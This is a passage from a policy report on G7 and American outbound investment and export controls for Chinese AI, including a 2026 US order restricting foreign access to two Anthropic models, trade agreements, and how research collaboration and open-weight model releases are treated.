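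The score also does not show that the summit caused members' actions. The assessment period, June 2024 to May 2025, includes the Treasury's final outbound investment rule, which would presumably count as a strong American action. But Biden had ordered that rule ten months before the leaders met in Apulia.

At the start of 2026, the United States was the only G7 member that had adopted a binding rule on outbound AI investment since the 2023 Hiroshima summit. It had been considering the idea for months before the summit.

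### The June 2026 order and the "trusted partners"

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian, the American AI developer Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models because of national security concerns about possible misuse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

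The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could be affected without knowing it, because a sales or programming tool may send requests to a model without its users being aware of it.

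Part 850 targets firms with ties to a country of concern. The June order made no such distinction, so a Canadian engineer lost access on the same terms as a Chinese one. Since the Hiroshima summit, G7 members had discussed how to work together to keep technology from outsiders, but for these two models the United States also shut out citizens of the other six members.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on the way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said that Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. Before the order, Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest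 AI companies, and the European Commission had its own plans for European AI. The order gave supporters of these plans a good example to cite.

On the sidelines of the opening dinner, delegates discussed, mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. These partners would get access to the most advanced American models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources on the idea, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies.

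If France had become a trusted partner, Anthropic would have had to work out which users were French, the kind of check it could not make in June. If a French bank had become one instead, Anthropic could have checked just that customer, but the bank might have had to stop some of its foreign staff from using the model. A list of companies would also have let Washington choose which European firms got the best tools.

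On 17 June the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and smaller developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere joined the leaders for a working lunch. Sunniva Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, describes the group's proposal as a bid for sharing frontier models. As the diplomats had predicted, the leaders published nothing about it that day. In the growth statement they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models. Finance ministers had already described the cyber group's task in their May communiqué, G7 (2026).

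Talks between Anthropic and the American government ended the ban. According to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards and promised the American government early access to test new models, quick warnings about misuse and help with security research. GovCon Wire lists no similar promises to other governments.

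The trusted partners scheme then seems to have lapsed, at least in public. Once Washington lifted the order, partners no longer needed an exemption. But the problem the scheme was meant to address remained. European banks had not had access to Mythos even before the order, according to Rose and colleagues, and the EU had been seeking access to study the model's implications. Nothing agreed at Evian would stop Washington from issuing another such order without consulting its partners.

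### What the G7 can and cannot supply

The G7 has given its members a shared account of the problem. In 2021, Reinsch could still argue in Washington that export controls already dealt with the dangers of investment abroad. By 2023, all seven governments had accepted in writing that their companies' capital, as well as their knowledge, could strengthen a threatening military.

The texts also make limits on outbound investment somewhat easier to defend politically, though it is hard to tell how much. A minister who proposes such limits can cite the Hiroshima statement and tell worried companies that their foreign competitors may soon face similar ones. Britain said within a month of that summit that it would consider outbound measures, and the European Commission's white paper followed in January 2024. The timing is consistent with G7 influence, but Washington was also pressing its allies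 directly, so the G7 statement may have been as much a result of that pressure as a cause of the British and Commission steps.

Sharing information may be the most useful thing the G7 can do, because the other members know so little about their own investors. For example, the US Treasury might learn from a notification that a French fund has joined an American one in backing a chip designer in Shenzhen. If American confidentiality rules allow it, US officials could tell the French government, which might otherwise never hear of the deal. French officials could then warn the fund, but without an outbound investment law they would have no general power to block the deal.

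The 2023 and 2024 passages on outbound investment do not specify which AI systems are sensitive, which countries are of concern or how large a stake must be to matter, so two governments could act on them and still treat the warehouse robot maker in Suzhou in opposite ways. The G7 cannot decide such cases for its members, and it has no authority over investors from other countries.

The G7 has coordinated much more closely on money laundering. In the annex to their Banff communiqué, the G7 finance ministers describe how the Financial Action Task Force, which the group founded in 1989, developed 40 recommendations that more than 200 jurisdictions are now implementing. Members regularly review one another's systems. A counterpart for outbound investment would need an agreed list of technologies, a common way of reporting deals and similar reviews, roughly the kind of standard that the think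 tanks asked for in February 2026.

Such a body would be harder to set up for outbound investment than for money laundering. Few governments want to defend money laundering, but some German and Japanese companies profit from their Chinese partners and learn from them. The G7 members jointly restrict Russia's access to critical technologies because the invasion of Ukraine left them with much the same view of the threat, but they have no comparable agreement about China.

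The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, shortly before the deadline for its broader outbound rule. It can then put outbound investment back on the agenda, but the other six members will still have to accept the wording.

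## Investors from other countries and the case for matching rules

If a Californian venture firm is barred from investing $30 million in a Hangzhou start-up, the founders can ask a fund in Riyadh, London or Tokyo for the money. If one agrees, the American ban would change who owns part of the company but not how much money it has. This substitution is the main reason Washington wants other governments to adopt similar rules.

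### A simple model of substitution

Suppose restricted investors would have supplied a share u of a funding round, and other investors replace a fraction r of that money. The company then loses this share of the round:

u × (1 − r)

In an illustrative $100 million round, Americans would have supplied $30 million. The company loses $6 million if other investors replace four fifths of that money (r = 0.8), and $24 million if they replace only a fifth (r = 0.2). The fraction can be negative, because some investors follow a well-known American fund into a deal. If the fund's absence led others to withhold $6 million as well, r would be −0.2 and the company would lose $36 million.

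The value of matching rules depends on who replaces the American investors. In the case where the company loses only $6 million, other investors have put in $24 million of new money. Suppose $15 million of that came from Chinese investors, $6 million from the Gulf and $3 million from the other G7 countries. If those G7 countries adopted the same ban and nobody else replaced the $3 million, the loss would rise from $6 million to $9 million. The bans would also block any money their investors had planned to put in from the start, but would not affect the Chinese and Gulf money.

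Know-how may be harder to replace than money. Money from Riyadh buys as much computing power as money from California, but a Californian partner may also know which chip designers want a new job and which foreign customers would try an unproven product. A fund that supplies the full $30 million may know neither, in which case r would be 1 for the money and much lower for the help. However, a new investor may bring things the Californian firm lacks, such as customers in its own country, and founders can hire advisers. If the American help was valuable, a ban could still have some effect after other investors replaced all the money.

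### Who has invested since 2023

The best-documented foreign newcomers are from the Gulf. In May 2024 Prosperity7, a fund owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco, joined a $400 million round for Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models. Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu* describes Prosperity7 as the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI company. Zhipu's earlier investors included Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent, Meituan and Chinese state funds, according to Silicon UK's *Saudi Fund Invests In China’s Biggest AI Start-Up*.

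Verdict, a business technology site, quotes a Beijing consultant as saying that Saudi Arabia had become so important to Chinese technology "because the US funds are not here". That would be consistent with Saudi money replacing American money, but the Zhipu round took place seven months before the American rule took effect, so the rule could have contributed only if investors left early. Saudi Arabia also had its own reasons to invest. According to Silicon UK, an unnamed person close to the fund told the *Financial Times* that the Saudis did not want Silicon Valley to dominate the industry.

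Gulf investors had turned to China before Biden's order. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, dates their move into direct investment there to 2019 and attributes it partly to poor returns from outside funds such as SoftBank's Vision Fund. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority opened a Beijing office in 2021. Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, followed in 2023, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) in 2024. *For Gulf investors, China is becoming more than a portfolio bet*, by Chen, puts PIF's investments in China at more than $22 billion, but that figure covers every sector.

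Some Saudi money reaches Chinese AI through Chinese managers. PIF's venture arm, Sanabil, invests through HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese business, and through Hillhouse. This makes know-how easier to replace than the example of the Riyadh fund suggests, because HSG's partners bring the contacts and experience they gained while working under an American name.

Gulf investors may also ask for more in return. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, issued $2 billion of convertible bonds to Alat, a PIF subsidiary, and agreed to set up a regional headquarters in Riyadh and build a factory in Saudi Arabia. If a young AI company had to open a Saudi office to get funding, r would not include the cost of that office.

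The evidence on Asian and European investors is much weaker. SoftBank of Japan used to fund Chinese AI, including surveillance companies such as SenseTime, but Verdict found it less active in generative AI. Europe's best-known investments are industrial partnerships, such as Volkswagen's with Horizon Robotics. Carmakers enter these partnerships for their own products, not because an American fund has left. PitchBook's totals do not separate these investors from American ones, so there is little public evidence that funds from the other G7 members have replaced much American capital.

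### Why a government might wait for others

In a simple example, two allied countries each have a fund that could invest in the same Chinese AI company. The investment earns a profit of 10, which the funds share if both are allowed to invest. The company's work harms the security of both countries, whichever fund invests. The table shows each country's profit minus the harm, using invented numbers.

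| Harm to each country | Both allow the investment | Only one restricts | Both restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 each | −3 for the country that restricts, +7 for the other | 0 |
| 7 | −2 each | −7 for the country that restricts, +3 for the other | 0 |
| 12 | −7 each | −12 for the country that restricts, −2 for the other | 0 |

If the harm is 7, both countries would rather restrict together than allow the investment together. But each does better by allowing it, whatever the other does. A country that restricts alone gives up the profit and suffers the same harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise at a summit does little to solve it. A reward or penalty worth more than 3 would keep a country from breaking a joint ban.

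If the harm is 12, a country wants to restrict as long as it is confident that the other will. Trust and shared information about deals could then be enough to get both to restrict, and the G7 can help provide them. If the harm is only 3, both countries are better off allowing the investment, and a government that sees the risk this way has no reason to join a ban. G7 members probably disagree in part because they differ on how large the harm is, and so on which row of the table applies.

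The zeros in the last column are correct only if a joint ban stops the investment. If Chinese or Gulf investors supply the money anyway, both countries lose the profit and still suffer the harm. In the middle row, each would end at −7, worse than the −2 they get if both allow the deal. The case for matching rules is therefore stronger for deals in which investors from the restricting countries bring something that others cannot.

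The United States has restricted investment without waiting for its allies. This makes sense if its officials think American investors are unusually helpful, since a ban would then reduce the harm even when investors from other countries replace the money.

### How Washington tries to bring others along

Part 850 includes an incentive for partner countries. Under US Treasury's *§ 850.501* (2025), the Treasury Secretary can designate a country after considering whether it addresses "substantially similar" risks from outbound investment. The Secretary can then exempt types of transactions involving that country's people and companies if its government is likely to address the security concerns adequately. The Secretary must consult the State and Commerce departments, publish the decision, and may later withdraw it.

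Suppose an American fund wants to buy a stake in an Osaka robotics company that earns most of its revenue through a subsidiary in Shenzhen. The company could count as a covered foreign person, and the fund might have to report the deal or drop it. If the Treasury had designated Japan for deals of this kind, the fund could go ahead. Such companies would then have easier access to American capital, but the benefit to Japan would probably be too small to justify a new law, since most Japanese companies do not depend on a Chinese subsidiary for most of their revenue.

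Congress has asked for more active diplomacy. The COINS Act, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4584 Multilateral Engagement and Coordination* (2026), encourages the Treasury to help allies develop comparable prohibitions and notification requirements. It recommends that the department draw up a strategy within 180 days of the new regulations and consider offering technical help. It requires a report to Congress within a year of the regulations, and then annually for four years, on which countries the Treasury is targeting and what stands in the way. If the Treasury issues its final rule on the deadline of 13 March 2027, the strategy would be due by 9 September, probably after that year's G7 summit, so officials would have to finish it early to make full use of the American G7 presidency.

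Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) reminds directors and officers that American rules also apply to Americans at foreign firms. When an American partner has to stay out of a London fund's deal in Hangzhou, the start-up still gets the fund's money but loses the partner's advice, which fits the official concern with intangible benefits. But a fund that often invests in China may stop hiring Americans for such jobs, especially if the Treasury adds its proposed reporting requirement. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use trade agreements to press partner countries to harmonise their measures, partly because of the worry that the rules "cast US persons as liabilities".

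### What the trade agreements require

Malaysia's agreement with the United States, signed on 26 October 2025, shows what such pressure can produce. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), Malaysia "shall explore the establishment of a mechanism to review inbound investment" for security risks and "shall cooperate with the United States on matters related to investment security". Malaysia could meet the first obligation by commissioning a study. The second is broad enough to include talks about outbound investment but does not require Malaysia to restrict it.

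The agreement is much stricter about exports. Malaysia must align with all unilateral American export controls in force and ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means selling a customer what an American company is barred from selling. The agreement has no equivalent rule for investment, so a Malaysian fund could take the American share of the Hangzhou start-up's round without breaking the backfill clause.

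Another clause might stop some investments. In it, Malaysia agreed to cooperate in restricting its nationals' transactions with companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List and certain Treasury sanctions lists. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so Washington could ask Malaysia to discourage a Malaysian fund from buying a stake in the company. The clause would not cover investments in a start-up that is on none of these lists.

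*The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the US Trade Representative (USTR), calls the agreement legally binding. A country that thinks the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after trying to consult "when practicable". The United States could respond with higher tariffs, though that threat depends on the president's legal power to raise them. It may also reward cooperation when it applies its export controls and investment reviews. Either country can leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement takes effect only after both complete their domestic procedures, and Malaysia's trade ministry was still assessing it in January 2026, according to The Sun Daily's *Malaysia assesses US trade pact to safeguard economic interests* (2026).

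The European Union has accepted broader wording, but in a political framework, which is a weaker form of agreement. In their August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU and the United States agreed to cooperate on reviews of both inbound and outbound investment. The EU had still not proposed outbound screening by that December.

### Pax Silica and smaller groups

The United States has also formed its own group, Pax Silica, to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to energy and data centres. It signed the group's declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel at the launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

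The group grew quickly partly because it requires little of its members. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. The group's projects are mostly commercial. At a June meeting in Washington, the American official Jacob Helberg announced a "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI supply chain products through Panama, according to The National (2026).

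Pax Silica could still matter for investment because of who belongs to it and what they want. The United Arab Emirates, a Gulf investor outside the G7, joined in January 2026. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a consultancy's briefing, predicts that members will benefit from advanced chips and some relief from export controls. It also says the Emirates had already promised, in a separate project on data centres, to align their national security rules with American standards.

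Offering access to chips can change a government's decisions. In February 2024 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, said it had given up its stakes in Chinese companies after American officials raised concerns about its links to China. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. No outbound investment law was involved. G42 needed American technology and decided it was worth more than its Chinese investments. Offering access to that technology may influence Gulf investors more effectively than a G7 statement.

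| Route | Who takes part | If a government does nothing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU | No penalty | Leaders meet once a year; no common outbound rule since they first raised the subject in 2023 |
| Exemption from the American rule | Any country the Treasury designates | It gets no exemption | The Treasury can decide without a treaty |
| Malaysian trade agreement | Two governments | The United States may act under its own law, for example with tariffs | Signed less than seven months after the tariffs it responded to; takes effect 60 days after both sides confirm their procedures are complete |
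| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | No formal penalty; possible loss of commercial benefits | From 7 to 25 signatories in about eight months |

### What allies object to

The sharpest objection in Malaysia was about sovereignty. Trade minister Zafrul Aziz told parliament that some people thought the negotiators had "surrendered our necks", according to BRICS Info. He answered that the deal was the best available with Malaysia's biggest trading partner, which had set a 24 per cent tariff and later lowered it to 19 per cent. The ministry said Malaysia did not have to change any law before signing, according to Newswav's *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront*.

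Most of the dispute concerned Article 5.1. When the United States restricts imports from another country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Zafrul said that guardrails in the text keep this from obliging Malaysia to follow American policy. He is partly right, because the measure has to address a "shared" concern and Malaysia could deny that it shares one. But Malaysia would then risk American tariffs, which weakens this protection. Article 5.1 covers import restrictions and would not require Malaysia to copy an American outbound rule.

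Allies also have reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in Europe and Japan soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Supporters of matching rules argue that Beijing would find it harder to punish seven countries than one, but China can still choose which country to hurt most, and a joint ban would not replace the chips that carmakers lose. Allies would need a plan to share the losses, or they could begin by requiring investors to report their investments, which would give Beijing less to retaliate against.

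American policy has also been inconsistent. Allies can cite the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the waiver of sanctions on Russia, which came days before the outbound proposal, as Wiseman and Tang noted. Rhodium Group calls much of the administration's approach to technology controls "laissez-faire" and mentions its "experimentation in deal-making with Beijing". A Japanese government that banned investment in Chinese AI would have to consider that Washington might relax its own ban in exchange for a trade deal and leave Japanese companies to bear the cost.

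Rhodium Group sees the October proposal as evidence that competition with China sets hard limits on such dealmaking. The programme is also harder for a president to abandon because it is based in statute. But when the US Treasury decides on national interest exemptions under the present rule, it may weigh American supply chains and technological leadership. It has to consult other American departments but does not have to consult allies.

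The Malaysian agreement will not reassure a government with these doubts. It requires that Malaysia "shall" align with American export controls, but provides only that the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account. It also leaves the United States free to impose new tariffs on Malaysia for security reasons, even if Malaysia keeps all its promises.

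## How the rules treat universities, publication and open models

The outbound rule covers investments, and most academic exchange involves none, so a computer scientist in Michigan could still write papers with colleagues in Hangzhou even if every American ally copied the rule. Export controls could apply to such work, but the American regulations exempt most published research. Limits on such collaboration therefore depend largely on the agencies that fund research, which can attach security conditions to their grants.

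### What export control leaves alone

American export controls don't cover published information, which broadly means information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. They also don't cover the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, reproduces the legal definitions.

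Research intended for publication qualifies "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018), sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers counts as publishing it, provided the authors intend to make it public.

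The exemption covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Suppose a chip company lends the Michigan group confidential, export-controlled design data. The group may publish its findings, but it needs a licence to show the data to a co-author in Hangzhou. The group would also lose the exemption if it let the company veto publication, though a short review to protect a patent application would not affect it. Some published encryption software also remains controlled.

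A researcher who loses the exemption does not always need a licence, because most AI software is not on the control lists. A company that keeps a controlled method secret needs a licence to teach it to a Chinese engineer. The exemption lets the company publish the same method without a licence, even though any Chinese engineer could then read it.

### Six things a researcher or laboratory might do

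The table shows how the rules apply to six common activities. The column on funders assumes that an American government grant supports the work.

| Activity | Outbound rule in force | Export control | Funder's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authoring a paper with a Chinese university | Does not apply | No licence for material meant for publication; controlled inputs may need one | Disclosure, and possibly a security review |
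| Publishing a method | Does not apply | No licence, with an exception for some encryption software | The grant may limit publication |
| Releasing an open-weight model | Does not apply | No licence once the weights count as published | The grant may limit release |
| Founding a joint laboratory with a Chinese firm | Applies if it is a joint venture that will do covered work | Licence for any controlled technology supplied | Disclosure; the tie may count against later proposals |
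| Taking equity in a former student's Beijing start-up | Notifiable, prohibited or neither, depending on the start-up's work | Applies only to controlled technology shared with it | Disclosure of the financial interest |
| Employing a Chinese national on controlled work | Does not apply | Often needs a "deemed export" licence | The grant may limit who can take part |

A Michigan professor can write a paper with a Hangzhou university on recognising vehicles in aerial photographs, even if a start-up across town could use the method in a military product. The professor can also write it with a co-author at Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. However, the professor could need a licence to send Beihang a processor for the project, or to take on a contract supporting Chinese military intelligence.

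The US Defense Department can refuse to fund a project that a professor could legally carry out with other money. Since June 2023 it has had a policy of reviewing fundamental research proposals for conflicts of interest arising from foreign influence, according to a best-practice paper by the G7's Security and Integrity of the Global Research Ecosystem (SIGRE) Working Group (2024).

Joint laboratories are harder to classify. The U.S. Treasury declined to define "joint venture" in the outbound rule and relies on the term's ordinary meaning, in which two parties contribute capital or assets and share profits and losses. It added that a licensing arrangement or a sale of goods and services would not ordinarily be one. It gives no separate test for universities in its explanation of the term.

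Suppose a Chinese company pays the Michigan university $2 million for research on robot vision, and the university publishes the results. The two share no profits or losses, so this is probably not a joint venture. If they instead put $1 million each into a new company that will sell a vision model for robots, and split its earnings, the new company probably is a joint venture, in which case the university would have to notify the Treasury. Many academic partnerships fall between these cases, such as one where the partners share a building and staff and agree to divide any patent income.

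The test depends on what the American partner knows about the venture's plans when joining. As with other investments, the partner does not have to leave if the laboratory later switches from medical scans to surveillance. American companies have often set up research centres and joint ventures in China, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policies require foreign firms to transfer technology to sell or operate there. Congress kept joint ventures on the list of covered deals in the 2025 statute, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

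The current rule treats a professor who buys shares in a former student's Beijing start-up like any other investor. It has no minimum investment size, so even $5,000 of shares could require a notice if the start-up trains a large enough model.

The rules are less clear about payment in shares. The Treasury exempts equity that employees receive as pay, reasoning that an employee who accepts shares generally does not supply capital. A professor who sits on a start-up's scientific advisory board may not be an employee, so the exemption may not apply. Universities sometimes license a patent to a young company in return for shares instead of a fee. A licence alone is not a joint venture, but acquiring the shares could be a covered transaction even though the university pays no cash for them.

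Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. American permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status are exempt. If a US university hires a Chinese graduate on a work visa to help design advanced AI chips, it may need a licence before it shows the graduate controlled designs. It would not need one for the graduate to do publishable research.

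The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models extended this principle from designing technology to using it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without changing its general regulations. Greenberg Traurig warned other employers that they might make a deemed export if foreign staff accessed the models through company software. A university with many foreign students would have faced the same risk. The letter that ended the restrictions on 30 June also lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

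### The G7's research security principles

Many of these activities are legal but may still worry governments, and the G7 has tried to give universities and funders a common approach to them. In their 2021 Research Compact, G7 members promised to support collaboration "that is as open as possible and as secure as necessary". They set up the SIGRE working group to draft principles and develop a "virtual academy" and a toolkit for the people who write research policies.

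The G7's *Common Values and Principles on Research Security and Research Integrity* (2022) distinguishes research integrity from research security. Research integrity means following the professional standards that make research trustworthy, such as honesty and academic freedom. Research security means protecting research from theft, interference and misuse that threaten a country's security or economy. One of the paper's eight principles is that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk. The paper also warns that excessive measures can discourage useful collaboration and that measures focused on particular ethnic groups can lead to racial profiling.

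The G7 science ministers said in an annex to their 2022 communiqué that they "acknowledge" the principles, but they did not promise to write them into law (G7, 2022). A 2023 annex describes the working group's mandate as identifying voluntary standards (G7, 2023).

The group chose not to draw up a full list of sensitive technologies or to focus on export control law, because other bodies were working on both. It also did not require national security agencies to take part. These choices helped keep the principles acceptable to universities, whose representatives sat on the drafting group. But the Michigan professor cannot use the principles to determine whether research on aerial images is sensitive, because someone must first decide how much security "as secure as necessary" requires.

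The group issued its best-practice paper in May 2023 (G7 (2023)) and republished it in February 2024. The paper recommends that governments tell researchers which fields are at risk, that funders weigh the risks against a proposal's scientific merit, that universities consider putting a senior manager in charge, and that researchers think about how others might misuse their results. A field counts as potentially at risk if it has both military and civilian uses, could bring large economic benefits, or matches a national strategic interest. Nearly all AI research meets at least one of these criteria, so they do little to identify the dangerous work.

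The G7 Virtual Academy pools materials on research security and integrity, according to the UK government's *G7 research security and integrity papers and G7 Virtual Academy*. By July 2024 the working group had finished its work, and ministers planned to open the academy to countries outside the G7, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council head pleads for openness at G7 science summit* (2024). At the summit, Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, doubted that scientists and their institutions were equipped to assess security risks, or that governments should make them do it. Her objection applies to a central part of the G7 approach, which relies on universities to judge partners that intelligence agencies may know much more about.

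National funders have gone further than the G7. Science|Business reports that Canada bars scientists from federal grants for certain sensitive subjects if they work with institutions it considers risky. Because that rule depends on the partner, it can apply to research that the scientists will publish in full. The US National Science Foundation is requiring well-funded institutions to have certified research security programmes, according to the University of Regina, and is spending $67 million on tools to help universities analyse risks.

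The later G7 texts add little to these principles. In 2025 the members' national science academies issued the Ottawa Declaration, which urges support for academic freedom, institutional autonomy and research security, according to Mondaq. The declaration represents the views of the academies, not those of their governments. In 2026 the G7 digital ministers addressed open AI models and treated openness mainly as an economic benefit.

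### The US-China science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement between the United States and China in 1979. It set the terms on which government agencies could work together in fields such as health, weather and earthquakes. The governments usually renewed it every five years, but in 2023 and early 2024 they agreed only to six-month extensions, and it lapsed in August 2024.

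On 13 December 2024, the United States and China extended their science and technology agreement for five years from that August and narrowed its scope. According to the State Department, the new version covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. It adds provisions on researchers' safety and data sharing, and a way to settle disputes.

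The agreement therefore leaves out the field where the two countries' researchers compete most closely. It also does not cover most people in that field, because it governs cooperation between public agencies, not the work of private companies or individual professors. The Michigan professor does not need a treaty to write an AI paper with a Hangzhou colleague, and the agreement does not protect the professor from a funder that dislikes the partnership. Its main value for such a professor is probably political, as a sign that both governments still accept some joint science.

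### Open-weight models

An open-weight release can transfer far more capability than a paper. In July 2024 the American company Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives its training compute:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta openly released a model trained with almost four times the computing power that serves as the general threshold for the current outbound rule's ban on investment in Chinese developers. Americans may not buy shares in a Chinese company that trained such a model, but they may still give that company a finished one, as Meta in effect did.

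Adapting the model costs the recipient far less than training it. At $2 an hour for a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the original training would cost about $53 million. Adapting the model with another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or roughly $3,400 of computing. The company would still need good data and engineers, but a $30 million investment from California would not have paid for the original training.

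Developers cannot reliably control how others use open models after release. Meta's licence forbade military use, but in 2024 Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an earlier Llama model for military intelligence work.

American companies can also download models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, adapt them and sell the results. None of this is an investment in the Chinese developer, and paying it for a licence would not ordinarily create a joint venture. But wide use in America improves the developer's reputation, which can help it recruit staff and raise money. Such "standing and prominence" comes first in the list of intangible benefits that Biden's order was meant to keep from Chinese firms.

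An American investor may also find it hard to classify a Chinese company that uses an open model. The outbound rule exempts fine-tuning for internal, non-commercial purposes, but the Treasury had not defined the limits of that phrase when Pillsbury reviewed the rule. A Chinese research institute that fine-tunes a model for its own experiments seems to qualify. If it then publishes the fine-tuned weights, the use is no longer internal, though it is still non-commercial.

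The Commerce Department has so far accepted that it cannot usefully control technology that is already public. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one. As open models improved, fewer closed ones would have needed a licence. The gap between open and closed models may already be small. A 2026 OECD paper for the G7 puts open models at about 90 per cent of the performance of closed ones, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

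Access to a closed model can be withdrawn after release, as the June 2026 order showed. Anthropic could switch off its two models because customers used them through its own systems and held no copies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Neither measure would have worked on weights that people had already downloaded.

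The government could try to block the release of an open model in advance, and the encryption rules, which keep some published software under export control, are a precedent. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects source code, and it is unsettled whether that protection extends to model weights, which are numbers that no person wrote. A ban would also deprive American researchers and small companies of a cheap source of models, while Chinese developers could go on publishing theirs. The case for a ban would be strongest if an American model were far ahead of every open rival and had abilities that a foreign army badly wanted.

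The wording of a developer's licence may also affect whether its model counts as published under American export law. The G7 digital ministers' *Vision on AI Openness* (2026) distinguishes four degrees of openness. The two most open kinds include the training code, and the most open also includes the full training data. "Open weights" models come with only the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. "Weights available" models have licences that restrict, for example, commercial use or the countries where people may use them. A "weights available" model might not count as published, because its users are not free to pass it on. A developer that used its licence to try to keep its model out of China could therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that gave the model to everybody.

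The ministers' text is non-binding and does not cover export law. It mainly praises openness but cautions that any assessment of it should consider "dual-use concerns", security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. The accompanying declaration, G7 (2026), credits open AI with "fostering international research collaborations". That same month, G7 trade ministers promised to address technology leakage. None of these texts explains whether releasing a powerful open-weight model counts as leakage or as a benefit of openness.

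## What security measures have done to research collaboration

Outbound screening is too new and too narrow for researchers to have measured its effect on science. Most of the evidence on how security measures have harmed research concerns investigations of scientists, visas, export controls and the general hostility between the United States and China. The four main studies rely on data from 2022 or earlier.

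### American scientists with Chinese partners

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into foreign money that scientists had not disclosed. By July 2021 the resulting investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it often prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. The department ended the campaign in 2022.

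*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this pressure affected scientists well beyond those under investigation. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had co-authored papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had co-authored only with researchers in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group published 2.1 per cent fewer medical and biological papers than the comparison predicted, and citations to their papers were 10.1 per cent lower.

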